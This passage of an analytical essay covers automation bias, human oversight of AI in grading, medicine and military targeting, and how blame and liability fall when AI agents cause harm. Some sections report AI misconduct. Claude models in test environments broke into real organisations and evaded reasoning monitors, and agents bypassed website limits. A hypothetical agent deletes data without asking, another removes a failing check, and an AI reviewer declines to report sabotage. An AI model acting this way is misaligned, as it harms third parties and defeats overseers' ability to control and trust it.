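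On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou says in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. A wish to avoid blame probably doesn't explain why they accepted the mistakes, because no real student's mark was at stake and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. In a school, students are more likely to appeal a mark that is too low than one that is too high, so someone besides the teacher is looking for harsh errors.

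### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors can also follow a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other doctors.

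The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have with none. It also used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but doctors might find it harder to stay alert for rare ones.

Automation bias also appears in tasks that need no expertise. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. Participants made almost no mistakes on most images, but an AI that was wrong about one type of image led them to misclassify that type more often than people who had no help, even though they could have caught the error by looking at the image.

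Warning people that the AI can be wrong helps somewhat. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with about 82% of those who hadn't. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to find the AI more helpful, so an organisation can't judge how well its staff check the AI by asking them whether they find it helpful.

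Reviewers can also give a machine too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists relied on the predictions less than they should have. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, which they often aren't. For example, if a radiologist and an AI both think a disease is twice as likely as not because of the same shadow on a scan, a radiologist who counts the shadow as two separate pieces of evidence would wrongly conclude that the disease is four times as likely as not.

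Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a human alone or an AI alone than to a human with an AI's help. Most oversight rules assume that the combination is better.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, the latter from Iranian state media. According to the Associated Press (2026), at least one of the missiles was American.

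In the Iran war, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and uses AI to help find and manage targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven's use in the campaign is well established, but its role in the Minab school strike is not. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The belief that a human made the final decision is the retired general's opinion, not an official finding.

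The Pentagon had not published its investigation's findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. In March, an official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Two officials gave a similar account in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). According to CNN, investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The administration had not directly accepted blame by then.

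Public information about the cause comes mostly from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that people had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence. These warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

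In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes of the strike. Erfan (2026), a newsletter writer hostile to the administration, summarised that report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which mentions only one of the four causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

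These accounts could all be partly true. An old record could have listed the school as a military site, Maven could have passed it on as a target, and a person could have approved it without acting on a warning. They would have trusted the software's recommendation but ignored its warning, so "over-reliance on AI" would describe only part of the mistake. Human error and AI error are hard to separate when people choose what data the software uses and how long anyone has to check it. Without the findings, nobody outside the investigation can say how much each contributed, or whether the school would have been hit without AI.

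People can make this kind of mistake even with systems that use very little AI. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The investigations mostly blamed human error.

### Advice and blame in national security

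Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who over-relies on AI in security decisions. Their 9,000 participants, from nine countries, tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was highest among those with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most.

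This might explain why the Greek teachers who felt confident with technology were not better at catching the AI's harsh marks, since many may have known just enough to trust it. But that is a guess, because the teachers rated their own skill. Participants in the aircraft experiment were members of the public, not soldiers, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. In the later experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, participants rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, so automation bias is not inevitable in these decisions.

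Survey experiments on autonomous weapons have produced mixed results about blame. Walsh (2015), in *Political accountability and autonomous weapons*, found that people still held military and political leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, but also blamed those who had designed and programmed it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Kneer and Christen asked people in the US, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Leaders who use autonomous weapons may therefore escape some of the blame, but probably not all of it.

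*AI in the Sky* (Malle and colleagues, 2019) describes a strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child at risk. Commanders had approved the strike, but a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone made the final decision. People blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, apparently because a pilot who launched was acting within a chain of command. This difference was much smaller for the machines. If real officers expect the same reaction, a person whose job is to stop bad strikes has a reason to let them through.

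After a strike like the one in Minab, the public could judge such an officer very differently. But the officer has to decide before the strike, when cancelling it is certain to annoy somebody and going ahead might or might not kill a child.

### What the rules require

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every use of force by an autonomous weapon. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. With some exceptions, senior officials must review a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, once before development and again before use. The directive also requires realistic testing of weapons and training for operators.

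The directive covers weapons, and software that recommends targets to people is not itself a weapon. The law of war still applies to the attack and requires its planners to take feasible precautions to verify that the target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported use of outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all such precautions. If a human made the final decision, as Petraeus believes, a rule requiring one to do so would not have prevented that failure.

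The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes but covers exam grading. It classes AI that evaluates what students have learned as high-risk, so Article 14, on human oversight, will apply to these systems. They must comply from 2 December 2027, which the 2026 amendments postponed from August 2026. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations to a human decision-maker. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, it also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

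Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Greek teachers had most of this, since they were qualified, could see which parts of the answer were right, and were free to change the mark. They still left much of the error uncorrected. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

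### Approval as a way to excuse a bad system

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore make things worse, because the promise of a human check legitimises algorithms that governments might otherwise have to fix or abandon. The agency can also use the official who approved a decision as a moral crumple zone, blaming them if something goes wrong.

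*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, drawing on the study of industrial disasters, that organisations can come to treat safety procedures as ends in themselves, without checking whether they reduce risk. They can also leave responsibility for safety with the people who use the product. Requiring a person to sign off every decision could easily become such a procedure.

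Green's argument is strong against untested oversight, but it doesn't show that human checks are always useless. Until Robodebt, compliance officers investigated income mismatches before raising a debt, and many of the false debts appeared after the government removed that step. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review both before the system is used.

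### When checking works

A simple calculation (not Green's) shows what such evidence would have to establish. Suppose a machine makes errors at a rate e. A reviewer fixes a share c of those errors, but also wrongly changes a share w of the correct decisions. If all mistakes are equally bad, the review reduces the number of mistakes when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

If a machine gets 5% of decisions wrong and a reviewer fixes half of those errors, the review removes 2.5 mistakes per 100 decisions. It is worthwhile only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than 2.5 of the 95 correct decisions, or about 2.6%. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, the limit falls to about 0.5%. A reviewer who helped with a poor system can therefore do harm with a better one, without getting any worse at the job. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues failed a similar test. The limit is looser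 when the machine's errors are much worse than the reviewer's. For example, cancelling several legitimate strikes may be acceptable if it prevents a strike on a school.

The reviewer needs enough time to do more than agree. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have "exceedingly small" windows in which to review targets. Spending half an hour on each of the first 1,000 targets in Iran would have taken 500 hours, or about 21 people working for 24 hours without a break. The US military could find that many people, and staff had probably prepared many of the targets well before the war. But reviewers need to spend their time on the doubtful cases, and a warning about old intelligence is a good way to find them.

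More time to review a machine's decision helps little unless the reviewer has independent information. Even a careful second officer will find nothing wrong with an outdated record if they have only that record to read, but a recent satellite image might show a playground at the site. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists performed better when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. It may also help to form a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, as radiologists do when they read a scan first without the AI's answer and then with it.

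A person with authority over a decision has to be able to stop it without suffering for it. An officer who can legally reject a target, but has to explain every rejection to an impatient commander, will probably reject fewer than they should. One remedy is to require a reason for approval too, at least when the software has raised a warning. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which may partly explain why they followed it.

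An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors, as Goulas and colleagues did. Airport security already inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The organisation can then measure the share of errors that reviewers catch and, using a sample of correct decisions, how many they wrongly change. Checking real outcomes matters too. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not whether a human or a machine decides.

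Proper review reduces the savings from using a machine. If a teacher takes twelve minutes to mark an exam from scratch and ten to review the machine's mark properly, the school saves only two minutes per exam and has to pay for the software. If the teacher instead approves the mark in ten seconds, the school saves nearly all twelve minutes and can still tell parents that a teacher approved it.

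## AI agents, displaced blame and liability law

An AI agent, software that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, can do a lot before anyone looks, whereas a teacher who approves a machine's mark can see the mark. Suppose a restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbour who runs an online electronics store. The restaurant's website is slow, so he gives an agent the server password and asks it to fix the problem. The agent finds that the server is full and, without asking him, deletes all order and delivery data older than a week. Most of the data belongs to the electronics store, and losing it costs the store's owner $100,000.

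The restaurant owner set the goal, a company supplied an agent that could delete files without permission, and the software chose which files to delete. The store owner had also ignored two emails recommending backups. Unlike a radiologist who overrules an AI, the restaurant owner didn't know there was a decision to make.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote this story for *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment on how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the law doesn't allow the AI to bear any.

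### Taking the AI off the list

The 199 participants, all in the US, acted as mock jurors, and each judged two of four stories. In one of the other three stories, a fan clones an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses the recording to fake her kidnapping. In another, a man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the last, an editor uploads an unpublished novel to an AI that later reproduces parts of it for strangers. Each victim loses $100,000 and sues both the AI's user and the company behind the AI.

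The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could change the percentages while a calculator showed the resulting amounts.

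In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. This was more common in the stories where the company had contributed to the harm (40% for the novel and 37% for the deleted data) than in those where it hadn't (16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet). One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no separate fault in the company, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the agent 35%, but thought it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

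Once the AI was off the list, its share had to go to someone else. Three participants gave the same first answer about the novel but different second answers:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the AI | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

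Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI to the victim or the user, and they measure this in two ways. Under the absolute measure, the company should take on the AI's whole share, as it did for Juror A. By that standard, blame leaked for Jurors B and C, and in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It leaked only to the victim in 23 of these answers, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17.

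The proportional measure assumes that everyone else's share should grow at the same rate:

new share = old share × 100 / (100 − AI's share)

The company's 40% then becomes 40 × 100/85, or 47%, which is what Juror B gave it. Only Juror C leaked blame by this measure, along with 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (The calculation is impossible for the two answers that gave the AI all the fault.)

So the 73% figure depends on believing that a company should answer for everything its AI does. The 27% figure doesn't depend on it, but it also doesn't show that jurors generally favoured the company. In the 26 answers that didn't leak by the absolute measure, jurors gave the company all or most of the AI's share of the blame, which would usually be more than a proportional split would give it. Beyond simple rescaling, then, about as many answers seem to have moved blame towards the company as away from it.

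The participants also differed from real jurors in that they all had a university degree, decided alone, and could quit if they struggled with the survey's questions on legal fault. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 quit.

### What the victim loses

Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and jurors at first put 50% of the fault on the company, 30% on the user, 20% on the AI and none on the victim. If the AI's 20% goes to the company, the defendants owe the victim the full $100,000. If half of it goes to the victim instead, the victim is 10% at fault. Under a rule of proportional reduction, the compensation is

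$100,000 × (1 − 0.10) = $90,000

Under a contributory negligence rule, which Maryland uses, a victim with any fault gets nothing. A victim with $100,000 in damages who is found 10% at fault therefore loses the full amount, rather than the $10,000 they would lose if compensation were reduced in proportion to fault. Many states bar compensation only when the victim bears about half the fault or more, so a victim whose share rises from 45% to 50% can go from receiving $55,000 to receiving nothing.

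Shifting blame to the user can also hurt the victim, because users usually have less money than AI companies. If each defendant pays only for their own share, shifting ten percentage points of blame from the company to a user with no money costs the victim another $10,000 of a $100,000 award. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who were careless with generative AI, which would let the victim collect the whole award from either of them. Nevada and Oregon already make this kind of exception to the separate-shares rule for toxic spills. Joint and several liability wouldn't help when the blame shifts only to the victim.

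The proposal would give an AI company a strong reason to limit what its customers' agents can do, since a company with 1% of the fault could have to pay the share of a user with 99%. According to the paper, this might slow smaller companies down. A company might also worry that sympathetic jurors would invent some fault to get the victim paid. In the third phase, which tested this, participants moved only 10 of 258 answers across a threshold in the rule they had learned, compared with 3 of 131 in a comparison group. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and called it a "small adjustment". Across all the rules, answers shifted about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour.

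Displaced blame could also affect whether a company uses an AI agent or an employee. Employers generally have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer liable for the whole award.

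If the employee had been an AI agent, the jury would have had to assign the employee's 19% share to someone else. Dividing it proportionally would have left the employer with 45/81, or about 56%, which is below the threshold. A company in that position would have saved money if software had made the mistake. A court could avoid this by treating an agent's actions as the company's own, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this would also remove a reason to replace staff with AI.

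### How much the agent decided

How much people blame an AI agent depends heavily on who chose the harmful step. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes experiments about a theft carried out by hacking bank accounts, in which the researchers varied how much the human and the AI each decided. Participants rated the human's blame and the AI's blame on separate 100-point scales, so the two ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

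| Version of the story | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks AI to make money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks human to make money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

A user who left the method to the agent got 37 points less blame than one who ordered the crime. Part of the gap is surely because the user had asked only for money, which isn't wrong. Having the AI also choose the goal made almost no difference, although the AI was seeking power in that version.

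A human got more blame than an AI for playing the same part. A human who chose to hack got a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same. A human who had only asked for money scored 50, compared with 26 for an AI. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as less free to refuse or to act on its own.

Other versions added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. Their ratings of the user fell, mainly when the AI had chosen to hack, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants might have judged a developer who had tested the system properly less harshly.

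The researchers also described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, this description cut the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. The way a company describes its agent could therefore affect how much people blame its customers.

These results seem to conflict with the bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which people held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. But those participants knew only that the team had made a mistake, not who had caused it. On a scale where 50 is an equal split, participants who imagined themselves in the team took 45 points of responsibility when working with a colleague and 56 when working with an AI. When participants judged someone else, called Jo, they gave Jo 55 points with a colleague and 64 with an AI.

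The stakes didn't matter much in another of the studies, where a filing error that only caused overtime for another team shifted about 11 points of blame to the human, and falsifying clients' finances shifted 13 or 14. The AI's lower perceived autonomy accounted for about 44% of the overall shift in that study, so something else must also have contributed.

The two sets of experiments are consistent if people blame an agent when they know it chose the harmful step, and blame the person working with it when they don't know who did. An employee who works with an agent then has good reason to want a detailed log of its actions. But the employer or the software company usually keeps the log, and may prefer not to publish it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their effect reverses when an AI has broad authority to act, which would be closer to how people use agents now.

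### Anthropic's changing account of its incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

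In the tests, the models were instructed to break into a fictional company's computers and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and extracted data from it. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

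Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. It said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its makers intend. But it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models' alignment. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and largely withdrew its July explanation, which had relied on the models' written reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic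 concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated.

Blaming the model did not clear Anthropic of responsibility, because Anthropic had trained it. The later account is more believable because Anthropic sells the models, and a wrong setting in a partner's test environment would have been a less damaging explanation. However, the account still comes from Anthropic's investigation of itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff.

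The incidents were also very hard to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic's first search missed the fourth, which dated from January. Automated monitoring may not solve this. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. If Anthropic hadn't searched its records and published the results, it might have faced no consequences for the break-ins.

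Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it started the search. It also paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its August update. By the end of August the tests and most of the training had resumed, with monitors that could block an action in real time.

More incidents became public in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that some of the websites belonged to the US government and that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

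These restrictions mainly affected testing and training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither was stopping. There is a reasonable case for treating tests differently, because the models in the cybersecurity tests ran without some of the safeguards that customers get. But an agent tested without the live internet may behave differently once a customer connects it to the internet, so the restriction could make some mistakes harder to find before release.

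### Who pays under the new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume this in some difficult cases. If several businesses are liable, the person can claim the full amount from any one of them.

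Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability to a victim by blaming a user or other third party who contributed to the harm, though the victim's own fault can reduce it. The directive still leaves large gaps, because it covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The owner of the electronics store couldn't use it to recover the cost of his deleted business records.

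AI developers that sell in the EU have more reason to test their agents, and perhaps to hold back any they are unsure of. Businesses that only use the agents may find them slightly more attractive, because an injured customer can now claim compensation from the developer more easily. Nobody can have measured either effect yet.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims that someone had been careless with AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which left these claims to each country's own law. Businesses that use agents benefit from this, since a victim who can't find out what the software did will struggle to prove anyone was at fault. It is hard to say whether the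 withdrawal increased the use of AI, because the proposed rules never applied.

Colorado has a narrower law, which passed in May 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. It covers discrimination claims about important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. Nguyen and colleagues explain that fault in these cases will be divided between the system's developer and the organisation using it, according to how responsible each was. Suppose an employer buys a biased hiring tool, uses it as instructed, and is found 30% at fault for a $100,000 loss. If each side pays only its own share, the employer owes $30,000 and the developer $70,000. This makes buying such a tool less risky for a careful employer and selling an untested one riskier for the developer. The shares would probably reverse if the employer had ignored the developer's instructions. This law is also too new to have had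 a measurable effect.

Insurers can make an AI agent's mistakes more expensive for a company without any new law, by adding the AI exclusions that Lucas described. A company with such an exclusion has to pay for the agent's mistakes itself, while its insurer may still cover the same mistakes by an employee. This gives the company a reason to keep the employee, especially if it is medium-sized and one large claim could ruin it. A very large company can absorb the loss more easily.

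A company with almost no assets may hardly care if its insurance excludes damage caused by AI agents. If it has $50,000 and its agent causes $1 million of damage, it can lose only the $50,000, and the victim goes without the rest. Exclusions could therefore discourage established companies from using agents while doing little to stop the companies least able to pay for the harm. Nobody seems to have measured this yet. A useful test would compare similar companies before and after their insurers added an exclusion, to see whether they gave their agents less freedom or stopped using them.

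## Does unequal tolerance make AI safer?

When a company expects more blame for an AI agent's mistake than for an employee's, it has a reason to make the agent safer. It could also decide not to use the agent, or make the agent's mistakes harder to find. Leniency has risks too, because a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to be careful with its software. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (Journal of Marketing, 2021) reports that people were more forgiving of marketing algorithms that failed than of humans who failed. But most of the debate is about whether to be stricter with machines, and some of the reasons for strictness have nothing to do with prejudice.

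### When every copy fails together

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robotaxis, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one car fails per day, and ten failures on the same day would be extraordinarily rare. If all the cars share a single fault, nothing happens on 9,999 days out of 10,000, and then the whole fleet fails at once. The average is one failure a day either way, but the standard deviation, which measures the spread around that average, is very different:

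independent faults: √(10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 1

one shared fault: 10,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 100

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, how they are spread over time doesn't affect the long-run total. But harm can grow faster than the number of failures, since a thousand cars stopped at once could block every route to a hospital, while one blocks only a lane. If harm rises with the square of the number of cars that fail in a day, the average daily harm is 2 with independent faults and 10,000 with a shared one, so the shared system would have to fail 5,000 times less often to do as little damage. Real harm probably doesn't grow that fast, but any faster-than-proportional growth justifies being stricter with a fleet than with the same number of separate drivers.

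Something like this happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis reportedly stopped in traffic, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu*. The Chinese news site Ifeng puts the number at 80 to 100 and reports that the cars lost contact with a cloud platform, which triggered the same rule in each car to stop where it was. That may be sensible for one faulty car, but several drivers ran into the stopped robotaxis from behind. Police reported no injuries. A company that can quickly rescue one stranded passenger may also not be able to rescue a hundred at once. One passenger waited almost two hours on an elevated road, and the car's emergency button didn't bring effective help.

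In November, Baidu's Robin Li said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026). This could be true despite the Wuhan failure, because nobody was hurt that evening and the failure would barely affect an average based on injuries.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a fix can reach every copy. Suppose the cars mishandle an unusual kind of roadworks, and each meets it on a different day. If the company fixes the fault after the first failure, the other 9,999 cars never make the mistake, whereas 10,000 human drivers would each have to learn to avoid it. But the company needs time to act, and the fix has to work. In Wuhan the cars apparently lost their connection at about the same time, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes months after the whole fleet had received an update.

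Another option is to make the copies less alike. Five independently written programs, each running 2,000 cars, would reduce the standard deviation from 100 to about 45. But the company would have to maintain five programs, and the real benefit would be smaller. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that models trained on similar data with similar methods share many weaknesses. Different companies can also share weaknesses. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) quote a British review's warning that financial firms increasingly rely on the same models and cloud services, so one change could affect many firms before any sees a pattern.

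These are good reasons to limit how many copies can fail at once, which a regulator can do without requiring a lower error rate from each car. Ifeng describes a mandatory Chinese standard, drafted by June, under which self-driving cars must handle a lost connection without remote help.

### What one error reveals

One mistake can also say more about a new machine than about a person. Suppose a hospital thinks a new program's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and the program gets its first case wrong. The chance that it has the worse rate is now

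(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

The hospital usually knows more about a new doctor than about the program, because she has had the same training as thousands of others. If only 5% of such doctors have the 10% error rate, the same mistake raises the chance that she is one of them from 5% to about 34%. The hospital could therefore reasonably worry more about the program after seeing the same error from both. It would also have learned something about every copy of the program, but only about one doctor.

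This inference weakens quickly as the program's record of correct answers grows. If the program gets 24 cases right before its first error, the two rates are again about equally likely. If it gets 99 right first, the chance that it has the worse rate is below 0.1%. The argument therefore supports strictness early on, but it can't justify the reaction in the 2015 forecasting studies, where many people had watched the model outperform the human and still bet against it. The record must come from the same software, though, so a major update can make much of it irrelevant.

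The kind of mistake also affects how people judge AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. This inference is less reliable for AI than for people, because AI's abilities are more uneven. Someone who can't add probably can't do calculus, but people may learn less than they think from an AI's failure at an easy task.

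### Software has no career to protect

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that institutions can't trust an AI agent the way they trust their staff, because the agent has nothing to lose. A pilot knows before acting that a bad decision could end her career. An organisation can retrain an AI or shut it down, but the consequences of a mistake fall on the people and institutions around the AI. He calls this "accountability asymmetry".

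His example is an agent assigned to fix a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by accepting less accurate calculations or by removing the check that shows something is wrong. A scientist who knowingly did either would risk her job.

DeBardeleben mostly agrees that the company should be held responsible, as it is when an autopilot fails, but he says liability often comes after the damage, so something else has to stop the agent at the time. He wants a separate process to approve what the agent proposes, and he wants agents to have narrow permissions and to take actions that people can undo. A second AI isn't necessarily an independent check. In a simulated test by Anthropic that he cites, an AI reviewer declined to report an agent that had sabotaged a training run, because the reviewer shared the agent's objection to the run. He also doubts that giving AI a stake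 of its own would help, since a system that wanted to keep running might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

Machines don't fear punishment, which is a good argument for stronger controls, especially on agents that can take irreversible actions. It is a weaker argument for demanding fewer errors from machines than from people. If a machine makes half as many mistakes as a surgeon, it does so without that fear, while the surgeon's record already includes whatever good the fear does. Fear can also make human decisions worse, as when a radiologist orders a needless scan to protect herself. The machine's lack of fear matters most in situations its record doesn't cover, such as when it takes a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

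If the software can't respond to blame, blame can make it safer only by reaching someone who can change it, and it may not reach them. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who worked with an AI. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI showed no reliable change. The researchers didn't test whether these two results differed reliably, so the finding is only suggestive.

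### How strictness can backfire

A strict standard can keep out a machine that is already safer than people, and RAND tried to estimate the resulting harm for cars. Sunstein and Gaffe call a particularly bad version of this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion". People may resist algorithms most in grave decisions, such as how to treat a critically ill patient, where better accuracy would save the most lives.

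Strictness about machine mistakes can also change how a company uses a machine without making the machine safer. The company might add a human supervisor who takes the blame but rarely catches a mistake, or move the machine to work where errors are hard to trace. *When Algorithms Go Bad* advises companies to publicise the technological supervision of their algorithms, because consumers then react less negatively to a failure. This publicity would protect the brand even if the supervision caught no mistakes.

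Developers also have more reason to hide failures. Let D be what a company loses by disclosing a fault, q the chance that someone discovers a fault it has hidden, and P the extra penalty for hiding it. Hiding the fault costs q × (D + P) on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if

P > D × (1 − q) / q

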